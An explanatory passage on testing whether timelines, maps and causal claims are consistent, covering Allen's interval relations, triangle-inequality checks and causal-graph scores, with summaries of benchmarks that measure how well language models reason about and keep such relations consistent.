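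- The call ends after the rain starts and before the rain ends. The party is going on that whole time, so the call ends during the party.
- The call starts before the rain does, but nothing fixes this moment relative to the start of the party.

The call may therefore have started before, when or after the party started. In Allen's terms, A overlaps, starts or is during C. A third claim that the call ended before the party began would contradict the other two, although any two of the three are compatible. Some compositions give no information. For example, if A is before B and B is after C, all thirteen relations between A and C remain possible.

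Checking every group of three events will find any contradiction if every pair has one definite relation. The check may miss contradictions when some pairs have no stated relation, as the loop of ten events shows.

### Why alternatives make checking hard

A definite relation between two events gives the order of their start and end points. "A overlaps B" means that A starts, B starts, A ends and B ends, in that order. A program can write all the relations this way and look for a loop in the combined order, which remains fast even with many events.

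Alternatives make a timeline harder to check because the program has to choose between them. In an example from Dechter and colleagues, John gets to work by car in 30–40 minutes or by bus in at least 60. Fred takes 20–30 minutes by car or 40–50 in a carpool. Today John left home between 7:10 and 7:20, Fred arrived at work between 8:00 and 8:10, and John arrived 10–20 minutes after Fred left home. Each of the four combinations of transport is a simple temporal problem, and the only impossible one is John taking the bus and Fred the carpool. John would arrive at 8:10 at the earliest, so Fred would have left at 7:50 or later and reached work no earlier than 8:30, after the 8:10 limit.

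Four combinations are easy to check, but twenty choices between two options give more than a million. In *Constraint Propagation Algorithms for Temporal Reasoning*, Vilain, Kautz and van Beek prove that checking Allen's relations with alternatives is NP-hard, like finding the smallest repair. They do this by turning 3-SAT, a logic puzzle already known to be NP-hard, into a timeline. Each statement in the puzzle becomes an interval that falls on one side of a marker if the statement is false and on the other if it is true. Further intervals ensure that the timeline is possible only if the puzzle has a solution.

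Some alternatives don't make a timeline harder to check. Suppose John started the newspaper before his coffee and finished it before his last sip, but we don't know whether he was still reading when he started the coffee. The reading may have ended before the coffee began, ended just as it began, or overlapped it. Two limits, one on the start times and one on the end times, cover all three possibilities. "Ruth and Omar used the room at different times" is harder to check because either of them could have gone first.

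Allen's method repeatedly composes relations and removes those that have become impossible. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of events. Vilain and colleagues note that the method never draws a false conclusion but can miss true ones. A tester can therefore trust any contradiction it finds, but a timeline may still be inconsistent when it finds none.

### How well models reason about stated relations

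When a tester supplies the relations directly, good models make few mistakes. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) tests models on the converse of each of Allen's relations and on all 169 compositions. It also tests whether they know which relations a given relation can change into as the intervals gradually shift or stretch. GPT-5.2 answered 192 or 193 of these 195 questions correctly, and 22 of the 33 model configurations got every converse right.

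Longer timelines are harder for models. In *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated timelines with 3 to 16 events and asked yes-or-no questions about relations that followed from the stated ones. A solver checked the answer and every step of the model's written reasoning. GPT-5-mini answered correctly with valid reasoning on 93.5% of the questions about three events and 72.5% of those about sixteen. Two mid-sized open models reached the right answer through at least one invalid step on more than a quarter of the questions.

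Part of the decline may come from the limit of 8,192 tokens (word fragments) per response, because the stronger models often reached it on the largest timelines. All the timelines were consistent, so the benchmark measures whether models can draw conclusions, not whether they notice contradictions.

### A test on 360 narratives

In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can extract a complete timeline from a story. They wrote 360 short English narratives, most set in Bangladesh, and labelled the relation between every two events listed for the same narrative. The narratives contain 7,627 events and 101,880 pairs. Only 22 of the narratives mention a year or a day of the month, so a model has to work out the order mainly from tense, words such as "while", and phrases such as "twelve days later".

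The researchers fixed the prompt, the answer key, the scoring program, the main measure and seven hypotheses before they queried any model. They recorded these choices themselves, without an independent timestamp. Each model then received a story with a list of its events and filled in a grid showing how each event related to every other. The grid covers each pair in both directions, so that one answer can be scored for accuracy and the other used to check that the two agree (if A is before B, then B should be after A).

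| Model | Pairs answered | Correct, all pairs | Correct, answered pairs | Converse violations | Consistent timelines, of those complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 60.0% | 45.2% | 75.3% | 0.3% | 212 of 242 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 48.1% | 35.0% | 72.8% | 6.4% | 138 of 222 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 57.7% | 32.8% | 56.9% | 21.3% | 68 of 207 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 34.5% | 20.2% | 58.5% | 37.6% | 19 of 114 |
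| Mistral-Nemo | 2.4% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 90.1% | 1 of 4 |
| Always "before" | 100% | 60.7% | 60.7% | – | – |

Answering "before" every time is correct for 60.7% of the pairs, and no model matched that accuracy. But this strategy never identifies any other relation. The main measure, macro-F1, gives all thirteen relations equal weight, and on it DeepSeek scored 0.270 while "always before" scored 0.058.

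#### Formatting failures

Most of the missing answers come from badly formatted grids. A story with 40 events needs 40 rows of 40 symbols. If a row had the wrong number of symbols, the scoring program discarded the whole row because it could not match the symbols to events. This happened to 18.3% of DeepSeek's rows, and more than three quarters of those had just one symbol too many or too few.

In stories with 8 to 15 events, DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini each answered at least 96.8% of the pairs. In stories with more than 40 events, the three models answered between 9.9% and 33.6%. Only 33 of the 360 stories are this long, but they contain 39.5% of all pairs, so they have a large effect on the totals.

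Sakhawat and colleagues later wrote a second scoring program. It keeps a symbol from a faulty row if the symbol's position is the same wherever the mistake lies, and it fills some remaining gaps by reversing the model's answer for the same pair in the opposite order. This raised DeepSeek's share of answered pairs to 83.6% and its accuracy on all pairs to about 63%, roughly the same as always answering "before". A model's score on a timeline test can therefore depend on whether it can count columns.

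#### Consistency and accuracy

DeepSeek violated the converse rule in 0.3% of the pairs it answered in both orders, but 24.7% of its scored answers were wrong. A program that assumes the events happened in the order listed, without reading the stories, would produce a timeline with no contradictions and get 60.7% of its answers right.

The two models with the fewest converse violations were also the most accurate on the pairs they answered. A high violation rate is therefore a useful warning of low accuracy, although only four models had usable results, which is too few to establish a pattern.

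Enforcing consistency helped little. A solver searched for a complete, consistent timeline that kept as many of the model's answers as possible. DeepSeek's accuracy on all pairs rose from 0.452 to 0.591, but nearly all of the gain came from pairs the model had left blank. Filling every blank with "before" and changing nothing else raised accuracy to 0.702. When the solver changed one of DeepSeek's answers, it turned a wrong answer into a right one only 42% of the time.

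#### Where the errors come from

Sakhawat and colleagues expected many errors on distant pairs to be failures of composition, where a model has two correct relations but doesn't combine them. Only 4.4% of DeepSeek's errors on events at least two sentences apart were of this kind, and the researchers conclude that the models mainly struggle to identify the relations in the text. But the errors include blank pairs, and when the scoring program discards a row, it also discards relations that the model could have combined. The 4.4% is therefore probably too low, although the near-perfect scores on *QSTRBench* also suggest that composition is not the main difficulty.

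Flashbacks caused particular trouble. On pairs where one event came before the other, DeepSeek was right at least 90.9% of the time if the story or the list of events gave the two in chronological order. When both put the later event first, its accuracy fell to 73.9%. Models also hardly ever recognized partial overlaps, and none had an F1 above 0.07 on them.

#### Problems with the answer key

The researchers' labels are inconsistent in 32 of the 360 stories. In all 640 faulty groups of three, A is labeled as meeting B, B as meeting C, and A as meeting C, where "meets" means that one event ends when the other starts. If the first two labels are right, A must come before C with a gap as long as B. A model that gives this answer loses a point. Leaving out the 32 stories slightly raises the scores and doesn't change the ranking.

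Other labels may be wrong too. On 665 pairs, at least four of the five models agreed on an answer that differed from the answer key, and nobody has checked which answer is right. The researchers haven't measured how often people agree on the labels, so we don't know what score a careful human reader would get.

Another limitation is the small scale of the experiment. All five models are small or inexpensive, each answered each story once, and the total cost was $8.84. The results show that a nearly consistent timeline can contain many errors, but they give little idea of how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

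### Asking the opposite question

A model may answer yes when asked whether a couple married before they moved to Maine, and yes again when asked whether they married afterwards. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, try to prevent this by having the model first write and answer an altered version of the question, for instance with "before" in place of "after". The model then answers the original question with the altered question and its answer in its context.

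They tested the method on three datasets. TempEvalQA-Bi has questions about the order of two stated events, TRACIE has questions about events that a story only implies, and MCTACO also covers durations and frequencies. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy, followed by the share of groups of similar questions in which it answered at least one incorrectly.

| Dataset | Direct answer | Vote over 40 samples | Counterfactual question |
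|---|---|---|---|
| TempEvalQA-Bi | 86.4% / 20.1% | 91.7% / 14.7% | 93.8% / 8.0% |
| TRACIE | 80.1% / 27.0% | 80.1% / 31.4% | 85.8% / 17.6% |
| MCTACO | 79.7% / 60.5% | 82.9% / 49.7% | 90.4% / 35.0% |

Kim and Hwang call the second number inconsistency, but it also counts groups where the answers are wrong but consistent with each other. TempEvalQA-Bi has 448 questions in 224 pairs, so we can separate the two cases. With direct answers, GPT-4o made 61 errors across 45 pairs, so it got both questions wrong in 16 pairs and one wrong in the other 29. If the correct answers in each pair are one "yes" and one "no", two wrong answers reverse the order of events and don't contradict each other.

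With counterfactual questions, the number of pairs with one error fell from 29 to 8, while the number of reversed pairs fell only from 16 to 10. The method mostly removed cases where the model gave the same answer to both questions, and was less effective when the model had misread the order of events.

A single counterfactual question worked best, and adding more made the results worse. The method also did little for questions that depend on explicit dates. On TimeQA, a dataset of such questions, it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 40% to 41%, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning reached 43.3%. The arithmetic check used on Ana's trip is better for dates.

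### Generating the whole timeline at once

A tester can ask a model about each pair of events separately or ask for all the relations at once. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Eirew, Bar and Dagan (2025) compared these approaches using GPT-4o and four sets of news texts. One of these sets, their own OmniTemp, has 30 news summaries, each with 15 to 18 selected events. Three annotators labelled every pair of events as before, after, equal or vague.

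They tried four versions of the whole-timeline approach. In the simplest, the model lists all the relations in one response. In another, it first describes the timeline in ordinary prose, then lists the relations. The other two combine five responses, one by voting on each pair and the other by using a solver to choose the best set of relations with no contradictions. The first four columns of numbers give F1 scores, and the last two give averages per OmniTemp document.

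| Method | MATRES | TB-Dense | NT-6 | OmniTemp | Contradictions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair by pair | 56.6 | 42.8 | 49.3 | 67.2 | 29 | 420 |
| All at once | 59.0 | 37.7 | 48.4 | 62.3 | 10 | 60 |
| Prose timeline first | 58.4 | 39.1 | 52.2 | 68.5 | 7 | 70 |
| Five responses, vote | 58.0 | 39.3 | 55.6 | 72.4 | 9 | 350 |
| Five responses, solver | 63.0 | 42.8 | 58.4 | 74.5 | 0 | 354 |

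Asking for everything at once cut contradictions by about two thirds, but it lowered the F1 score on three of the four datasets. Writing a prose timeline first recovered most of that drop. The solver version matched or beat the pairwise method on every dataset and cost $0.15 per document instead of $0.70.

Voting on one question at a time raised the F1 score on OmniTemp from 68.5 to 72.4, compared with a single response that begins with a prose timeline, but it also raised the number of contradictions from 7 to 9.

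The solver improved on the vote by 2 to 5 points on every dataset, while the solver in the 360-narrative study added almost nothing beyond filling gaps. A likely reason is that Eirew and colleagues gave their solver five responses. If all five agree on one relation and only three agree on another, the solver can change the one with less agreement. The other solver had at most two answers for each pair, one in each direction, and DeepSeek's two almost always matched.

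This solver is useful for building a timeline, but it can hide the errors that a consistency test should find. Given Ana's story, it would change one of the relations and return a possible trip. A tester therefore has to check the text for contradictions before the solver changes any relations.

At that stage, however, many of the contradictions come from the model misreading the text. The news summaries in OmniTemp are presumably mostly consistent, yet GPT-4o's unrepaired timelines contained between 7 and 29 contradictions per document. A checker that reported all of these would mostly raise false alarms. To tell which contradictions are real, the tester can trace each contradictory loop back to the sentences behind it and recheck only those.

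## Checking maps and spatial descriptions

A description of a place limits where things can be, much as dates limit when events happened. A tester can check the description of an invented island the same way as Ana's trip, by writing down the limits and looking for positions that satisfy all of them. But a map has two dimensions, which makes some contradictions harder to find.

### Rules that a described place must follow

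Suppose a novel takes place on an invented island. Its map has to obey several rules:

- Containment: if a village is in Esk county, and Esk doesn't overlap Tarn county, the village is not in Tarn.
- Borders: if a lake lies inside Esk without reaching the county's edge, it cannot border Tarn.
- Compass directions: a town that is northeast of another is both further north and further east. A program can treat each direction as a timeline and look for loops, such as A east of B, B east of C, and C east of A.
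- Distances: no route between two towns can be shorter than the straight line.
- Travel times: a trip takes at least the straight-line distance divided by the top speed. A rider who never exceeds 15 km/h needs at least eight hours to cover 120 km.

Some of these rules work for points but not for regions. *A Survey of Qualitative Spatial and Temporal Calculi* (Dylla, Lee and colleagues, 2015) describes a system in which one region is south of another only if all of it lies directly below the other. If a narrow county sits above a wide one, the narrow county is north of the wide one. But the wide county is not south of the narrow one, because parts of it lie to the southwest and southeast. A checker that treats "north of" and "south of" as exact opposites would report a false contradiction here.

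Vague words such as "near" need a range, just as "about three days" does. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) asked small open models whether pairs of UK electoral wards were close together. The answer key counted wards as close if they were within about 48 km of each other. Llama-3.1-8B's yes-or-no answers implied a limit of about 17 km, but its choices among three named wards implied a limit of 43 km.

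As with timelines, a program that combines relations three places at a time can miss contradictions, as Dylla and colleagues point out. For example, suppose a building has three floors, and Ana's office is above Ben's, Ben's is above Carla's, and Carla's is above Dan's. Three floors are enough for any three of these offices but not for all four.

### Distances that no map can satisfy

Suppose the straight-line distances are 100 km from Alder to Birch, 50 km from Birch to Cedar, and 200 km from Alder to Cedar. Going from Alder to Cedar through Birch would take only 150 km, which is shorter than the straight line, so at least one distance is wrong. The distances violate the triangle inequality, which is the rule that no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined.

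Suppose four towns are each 100 km from the other three. Any three form a triangle with equal sides, so every triangle test passes. But no flat map can show all four at these distances. If A and B are 100 km apart, only two points are 100 km from both, one on each side of the line between them. C and D must each be at one of these points, so they are either about 173 km apart or in the same place. The six distances form a minimal conflict, because any five of them fit on a map.

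The Earth's curvature allows four places to be equally far from one another only if each pair is about 12,200 km apart.

To test a full table of straight-line distances, a program can try to place the towns:

1. Put the first town at (0, 0) and the second at (c, 0), where c is the distance between them.
2. For any other town, let a and b be its distances from the first and second towns. Its coordinates satisfy x = (a² − b² + c²) ÷ 2c and y² = a² − x². If y² is negative, the distances break the triangle inequality.
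3. Choose a third town that is not on the line through the first two, and use the positive value of y. (The negative value would produce a mirror image of the same map.)
4. For each remaining town, use its distance from the third town to choose between the positive and negative values of y.
5. Compare the rest of the table with the map.

In the four-town example, C and D must each have an x of 50 and a y of either 86.6 or −86.6, so they can't be 100 km apart.

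Distances to three towns are enough to fix the position of every other town. So if a complete table of exact distances is impossible, the distances among some group of at most five towns are impossible too. If some distances are missing, the smallest set of conflicting claims can be any size. Suppose eleven towns form a chain, each 10 km from the next, and the last is 200 km from the first. These eleven claims conflict, but any ten of them are compatible.

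When distances are approximate, a program can search for the map that fits them best and compare the remaining errors with the allowed range. The best fit for the four towns is a square with sides of about 83 km and diagonals of about 117 km. The description is therefore possible only if "about 100 km" allows an error of about 17 km. For larger tables, a search may miss the best map, so failing to find a map that fits doesn't prove that none exists.

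Road distances need looser rules than straight-line distances because roads bend. Four towns can each be 100 km from the other three by road if each lies at the end of its own 50 km road from a central junction. The shortest road distances still obey the triangle inequality, because a driver can always go through a third town. Distances of 100, 50 and 200 km between three towns are therefore impossible, unless the 200 km refers to a longer route that people prefer.

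Travel times may also depend on direction. A boat might take two hours downstream and three hours back, so the tester needs a separate entry for each direction. The fastest trip from A to C cannot take longer than the fastest trip from A to B plus the fastest from B to C, unless the traveller has to wait at B, for example for a ferry.

### How well models combine spatial relations

QSTRBench, the May 2026 benchmark by Cohn and Blackwell, covers six sets of spatial relations and three sets of temporal relations, including Allen's. Researchers call such a set, with its rules for combining relations, a calculus. In the 1,806 questions, models must reverse a relation, combine two, or list the relations that could come next if the objects gradually moved or changed shape.

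The prompt defines the relations, and an answer counts as correct only if it lists exactly the right ones. Cohn and Blackwell tested 32 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The table shows GPT-5.2's accuracy over three runs with its reasoning effort set to high.

| Calculus | What it describes | Relations | Questions | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Algebra | Order of two moments | 3 | 15 | 100% |
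| Allen's Interval Algebra | Order and overlap of two events | 13 | 195 | 99% |
| INDU | The same, and which event lasts longer | 25 | 675 | 98% |
| Cardinal Direction Calculus | Compass directions between points | 9 | 99 | 100% |
| STAR | Numbered directions between points | 9 | 99 | 100% |
| RCC-5 | Overlap and containment of regions | 5 | 35 | 95% |
| RCC-8 | The same, and whether edges touch | 8 | 80 | 95% |
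| 9-Intersection Model | Much the same relations as RCC-8, defined differently | 8 | 80 | 95% |
| RCC-22 | Regions with hollows | 22 | 528 | 78% |

GPT-5.2 answered 92% of all questions correctly, and 98% when RCC-22 was excluded. More than four fifths of its errors were on RCC-22, a calculus that covers cases such as a boat in a harbour, where one region lies in a hollow of another without overlapping it. GPT-5.2 also repeated some errors on simpler questions. For instance, it never recognized that two partly overlapping regions can become equal as they change shape.

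The amount of reasoning made a large difference. GPT-5.1 scored only 22%, but it wrote an average of 24 tokens per question, while GPT-5.2 wrote 1,845 at its default setting. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, scored 6%.

A model used as a checker may reject a valid map if it leaves out a possible relation, or miss a contradiction if it includes an impossible one. When combining two relations, 28 of the 33 model configurations left out possible relations more often than they added impossible ones. Most of the best models, including GPT-5.2, added impossible relations more often than they left out possible ones.

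The benchmark tests one inference at a time, and Cohn and Blackwell leave the checking of whole sets of relations to future work. They note that existing reasoning programs would answer every question correctly if someone translated the text accurately. For long descriptions, a tester can therefore use a model to extract the relations and a program to combine them.

### Counting the answers that create loops

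Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) test whole sets of answers in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*. They asked 12 models to compare every pair of objects in a set, in both orders, so a set of 20 objects produces 380 questions. The comparisons covered the order of artworks and births on a timeline, the relative positions of US cities, US states and invented places on a plane, and the relationships between people in a family tree.

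We can score the answers about east and west by drawing an arrow for each answer from the western place to the eastern one. The answers are consistent if the arrows form no loops. The inconsistency score is the smallest number of arrows we must remove to break every loop, divided by half the number of questions. For example, a model that always answers "west" would place A west of B and B west of A, so every pair would form a loop. We would have to remove one arrow from each pair, which gives a score of 100%.

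Finding the smallest number is NP-hard, so Lin and colleagues estimate it. They put the objects in order, mainly by how many arrows point to each one, and count the arrows that point backwards. This count can overstate the inconsistency.

The table shows results for six of the models. The first two columns of numbers are inconsistency scores for questions the models answered from memory. The other three are error rates for questions where the prompt supplied the facts. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for east–west and the second for north–south.

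| Model | Artworks | US states | Invented map, coordinates given | Invented map, chain of directions | Family tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 0.9 / 1.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 72.7 / 72.2 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 | 0.4 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 26.7 / 26.2 | 9.8 |
| o4-mini | 14.7 | 0.7 / 1.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 3.2 | 2.0 |
| o1-mini | 21.9 | 2.3 / 2.7 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 6.3 / 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9 | 88.2 / 24.0 | 59.5 / 30.1 | 76.2 / 76.9 | 68.6 |
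| Qwen3-235B | 21.2 | 79.5 / 79.0 | 62.6 / 72.7 | 70.4 / 80.7 | 8.8 |

Most of the larger models did well on US geography, but Qwen3-235B did not. Many models confused east and west when they compared negative longitudes such as −82° and −91°. The invented map was much harder for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 when the prompt gave each place's position relative to the previous one, because they had to add up the steps. In the family tree, most errors involved in-laws or a person's sex. For example, DeepSeek-R1 described the same person as one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

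The error rates reported for the invented maps may be about twice the true rates. Guessing between east and west would be wrong only half the time, yet many of the reported rates are well above 50%. Most of them also match a whole number of errors out of 190, the divisor for the inconsistency score, rather than out of 380. If the reported rates are twice the true ones, GPT-4o got about 36% of the directions wrong in the chain test.

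Lin and colleagues also propose two ways to repair the answers. The first puts the objects in order and reverses every arrow that points backwards. The second gives each object a position on a line and gradually adjusts the positions to fit the answers. An answer that i comes before j adds a penalty of

max(0, 1 + xᵢ − xⱼ),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the positions of i and j. The penalty is zero once j is at least one unit beyond i. For a two-dimensional map, the program does this separately for each axis.

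When Lin and colleagues reversed a small share of the true relations between US states, the second method recovered nearly all of the correct order. Its errors increased roughly in proportion to the share reversed. Neither method can fix a map that is mostly wrong, because both keep what most of the answers support. Qwen2-7B's map of the states still looked almost random after repair.

### Real maps and invented maps

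A model that has learned where American cities are can answer questions about them consistently without comparing its answers, because true claims about real places never contradict each other. With an invented map, the model has to keep track of what the text has already established. Good results on real places are therefore weak evidence that a model can keep its claims about an invented place consistent.

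Training can give a model a coherent map. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on distances and bearings between 1,024 places in a simulated city. After seeing 80% of the pairs, it predicted the distances for the rest with an average error of 0.11%. A small network could also read each place's coordinates from the model's internal state to within about 1.2 km on average, on a map 100 km wide. But the training data repeated the same information many times, whereas a story may mention a distance only once. One distance and one bearing from a known place are enough to locate another place, and the model had about 400 distances and bearings for each place even when it saw only 40% of the pairs.

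The model was less consistent about roads, and had learned common routes better than the road network as a whole. After training on shortest routes, it found the exact shortest route for 84% of new pairs of locations. But when Xia and colleagues forced it onto a different road partway through, it chose a valid next road only 12% of the time.

In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate remembering places from predicting what unfamiliar areas are like. They trained three open models on descriptions of locations in Los Angeles and London, taken from Airbnb listings, and withheld some areas. Coordinates written as text worked best overall for locations in the training data, but a numerical encoding that keeps nearby locations close together usually worked better for new areas. With GPT-OSS in Los Angeles, this encoding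 raised the similarity to real descriptions from 0.533 to 0.552, while copying descriptions from the nearest known locations scored 0.521. The gains are modest, and the study doesn't test whether the descriptions are consistent with one another.

Learning facts about a map doesn't guarantee consistent answers. Lin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the coordinates of US states, and its recall of them rose from 27% to 96%, but its inconsistency score when comparing the states stayed at about 33%. Radouane and colleagues asked pairs of opposite questions about UK wards, such as whether one ward was east of another and whether it was west of it. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B answered 49% of the questions correctly but got both questions in a pair right only 0.3% of the time, so it nearly always gave the same answer to both. Two "yes" answers contradict each other, but two "no" answers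 may not, since the ward could be due north.

There is much less evidence about invented maps. Of these studies, only the one by Lin and colleagues describes an invented map in the prompt and tests whether models notice contradictions in it. They gave models incompatible directions between places and allowed them to answer "inconsistent". The models recognized the problem in the following shares of 380 questions:

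- o4-mini: 99%
- o1-mini: 91%
- DeepSeek-R1: 58%
- GPT-4o: 15%

Lin and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for consistent maps, so a model that always answered "inconsistent" would get a perfect score. The questions may also all be about the same map, because 20 places produce exactly 380 ordered pairs. In other benchmarks, such as StepGame and DecompSR, models are given directions between invented objects and must work out how two of them are related. Cohn and Blackwell report that models do worse on these as the number of steps grows, but the questions test inference rather than consistency.

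None of these studies checks a map that the model invented. A tester could do this without an answer key by asking a model to invent a country with eight towns, then asking for the 28 straight-line distances between them one at a time, with the earlier answers still in the conversation. The placement test would show whether any flat map fits those distances.

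## Checking causal chains

Causal claims are harder to check than dates because whether they conflict depends partly on what the writer means by "cause". For example, the same set of claims can describe either an impossible loop or an ordinary vicious circle.

### Four ways for causal claims to conflict

- **An effect comes before its cause.** A text says that a newspaper article made a minister resign, but the minister resigned the day before it appeared. A timeline check catches this. In *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts*, Koupaee, Bai and colleagues (2025) treat the right order as necessary for causation but not sufficient.
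- **The causes form a loop.** A flood cut the power, the power cut stopped the pumps, and the stopped pumps caused the flood. If each cause comes before its effect, the flood came before itself.
- **The text has already ruled out the cause.** An alarm woke the guard, but an earlier page says that someone had disconnected it. The guard may still have woken up, so only the explanation is wrong. (An event with no stated cause is a gap rather than a contradiction, and matters mainly in stories.)
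- **No causal graph fits the claims.** A causal graph has a dot for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Suppose a text says that hot weather raises both ice cream sales and drownings, but that sales and drownings are unrelated. Two things with a shared cause normally rise and fall together, so no ordinary graph produces this pattern.

### A loop of four believable links

Suppose a report on a struggling café makes four claims:

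1. Having fewer staff makes customers wait longer.
2. Longer waits lead to worse reviews.
3. Worse reviews reduce the café's income.
4. Lower income makes the owner cut staff.

Each of the four causal claims is plausible, and any three can be true together. But if each variable has a single fixed value and nothing can cause itself, all four can't be true together, so they form a minimal conflict.

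Most readers would see no mistake here, because they assume that the links take time. Adding dates to the variables makes this explicit. Staffing in January affects waits in January, which affect reviews in February, income in March and staffing in April. Staffing in January and staffing in April are separate variables, so the arrows never return to their starting point and the cycle becomes a legitimate feedback loop.

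The dated version can still contain a contradiction, for instance if the owner cut staff in January because of the fall in income in March. A loop of single events, such as the flood, is always a contradiction. A loop of quantities that change over time is one only if the text leaves no time for the effects to come round. (Some economic models let two quantities determine each other at the same moment, so the ban on cycles is itself an assumption to report.)

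### When two links don't make a chain

It is tempting to conclude from "A causes B" and "B causes C" that A causes C. Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *ReCo*, describe two common reasons why this can fail:

- **Threshold effect.** Swimming in the sea makes people swallow salt water, and swallowing salt water causes dehydration. But a swimmer swallows tens of millilitres, and dehydration takes hundreds.
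- **Scene drift.** A video game can lead to a dispute, and a dispute can lead to a red card, but only if the dispute happens in a football match.

If a checker adds "swimming in the sea causes dehydration" to its list of claims and the text denies this, the checker will report a false conflict. The extractor can prevent this by keeping the amount and setting in each claim.

Xiong and colleagues had annotators mark where five-event chains broke down in 2,911 Chinese and 1,400 English examples. They then trained a small network to judge whether a chain was reliable. It was right 71.8% of the time in English and 66.0% in Chinese. The published precision and recall imply that about 66% and 60% of the test chains were reliable, so the network did only about six percentage points better than calling every chain reliable. Current models are far more capable, but the result shows that plausible links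 don't reliably indicate that the whole chain holds.

### Two scores for a set of causal claims

In *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility*, Jahn and Janzing (2026) propose two ways to score causal claims when nobody knows the true causes. Both need a claim about every pair of variables, so seven variables require 21 claims. Both also assume acyclicity, meaning no variable causes itself, even indirectly. A tester therefore has to attach dates to the variables in a feedback loop before using either score.

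#### Claims with numbers

The compatibility score applies to claims such as "raising A by one unit raises B by half a unit". It assumes that effects are linear and that the tester has data on how the variables correlate.

If all the claims follow one causal order, exactly one linear model fits both the claims and the data, whatever the numbers are. There is no outright contradiction to find, so Jahn and Janzing ask whether the model is plausible. They look at confounding, the part of a correlation that the claimed effects don't explain and that something unmeasured must account for. A model with more variables can explain more of the correlations, so it should normally need less confounding than the separate pairs do. The score is

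the sum over all pairs of (u² − v²),

where u is the correlation left unexplained by the claim about that pair alone, and v is the correlation left unexplained by all the claims together.

Their three-variable example works as follows if we call the variables training, fitness and race results. Each pair has a correlation of 0.5, and a model claims that each effect is also 0.5. Taken separately, the claims explain everything. But training also improves both fitness and results, which adds to the correlation between those two:

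1. Half of training's effect on results (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) passes through fitness, which leaves 0.25 that doesn't.
2. Training therefore adds 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 to the correlation between fitness and results.
3. Together, the claims predict a correlation of 0.625, so some hidden factor must reduce it by 0.125.

| Claimed effect of fitness on results | Unexplained by this claim alone | Unexplained by all claims | Score |
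|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.016 |
| 0.33 | 0.167 | 0 | +0.028 |

A negative score is evidence against the claims but not proof, because a hidden factor sometimes works against the measured ones. Jahn and Janzing prove that true claims score above zero on average if the effects in randomly drawn models are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

They also tested the score on artificial models by adding random errors to the true effects. Most sets of true claims scored above zero, but that share fell steadily as the errors grew. The score separated good claims from bad ones better with more variables and more links between them.

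Next, ten language models received the correlations between seven measures of countries, including literacy, income, smoking and life expectancy. Each model chose a causal order and estimated all 21 effects. More capable models tended to score higher, but many models scored below zero. Random numbers with the same spread as the models' estimates scored above zero, so a positive score doesn't show that a model understands the subject.

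#### Claims without numbers

The incompatibility score applies to simpler answers: whether one variable affects the other, in which direction, and whether confounding also links them. A full set of answers is compatible only if it meets three conditions:

- The arrows form no cycle.
- If a chain of arrows leads from A to B, the answer for that pair is that A affects B.
- If something affects both A and B, even indirectly, the answer for that pair includes confounding.

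The last two conditions rely on faithfulness, the assumption that causal effects don't cancel out exactly. A good thermostat violates it. Cold weather cools a house and also makes the heating come on, so the indoor temperature stays the same and appears unrelated to the weather. The swimmer's small dose of salt water violates faithfulness too, because the dose has no effect at the end of the causal chain.

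The score is the smallest number of arrows and confounding marks that someone must add or delete to meet all three conditions. Suppose a model gives the four undated café links, reports no effect between the other two pairs, and never reports confounding. Deleting the link from income to staffing breaks the cycle, but the remaining chain implies that staffing affects reviews and income, and the model's answers don't include those effects. Also deleting the link from waits to reviews removes those implied effects, so the score is 2.

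Finding the exact score is NP-hard, so Jahn and Janzing use an approximation that can be too high but never too low, and is zero exactly when the true score is zero. They planted errors in correct answers about artificial graphs, and the average score rose with the number of errors. The average was close to the true number of errors for small or sparse graphs and too high for large, dense ones.

When the language models answered questions about the same seven measures, only one set of answers scored zero, and it linked every pair. Several other low scores came from models that reported effects and confounding for almost every pair. Such answers satisfy the conditions easily but give little information. Among sets with at most two thirds of the possible links, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 4.

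Jahn and Janzing warn that a good score shows only that the claims "pass a sanity check", not that they are correct. They add that a tester should also consider how informative the claims are.

### Asking about two variables or three

Early methods for getting causal graphs from language models involved asking about one pair of variables at a time. Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Order*, found that the combined answers often contained thousands of cycles. Part of the problem is that a question about a pair doesn't separate direct from indirect causes. A person who is asked whether smoking causes respiratory disease will say yes, even if the graph already has arrows from smoking to lung damage and from lung damage to disease. The extra arrow doesn't create a cycle by itself, because it points the same way as the chain. Cycles appear when the model also gets directions wrong.

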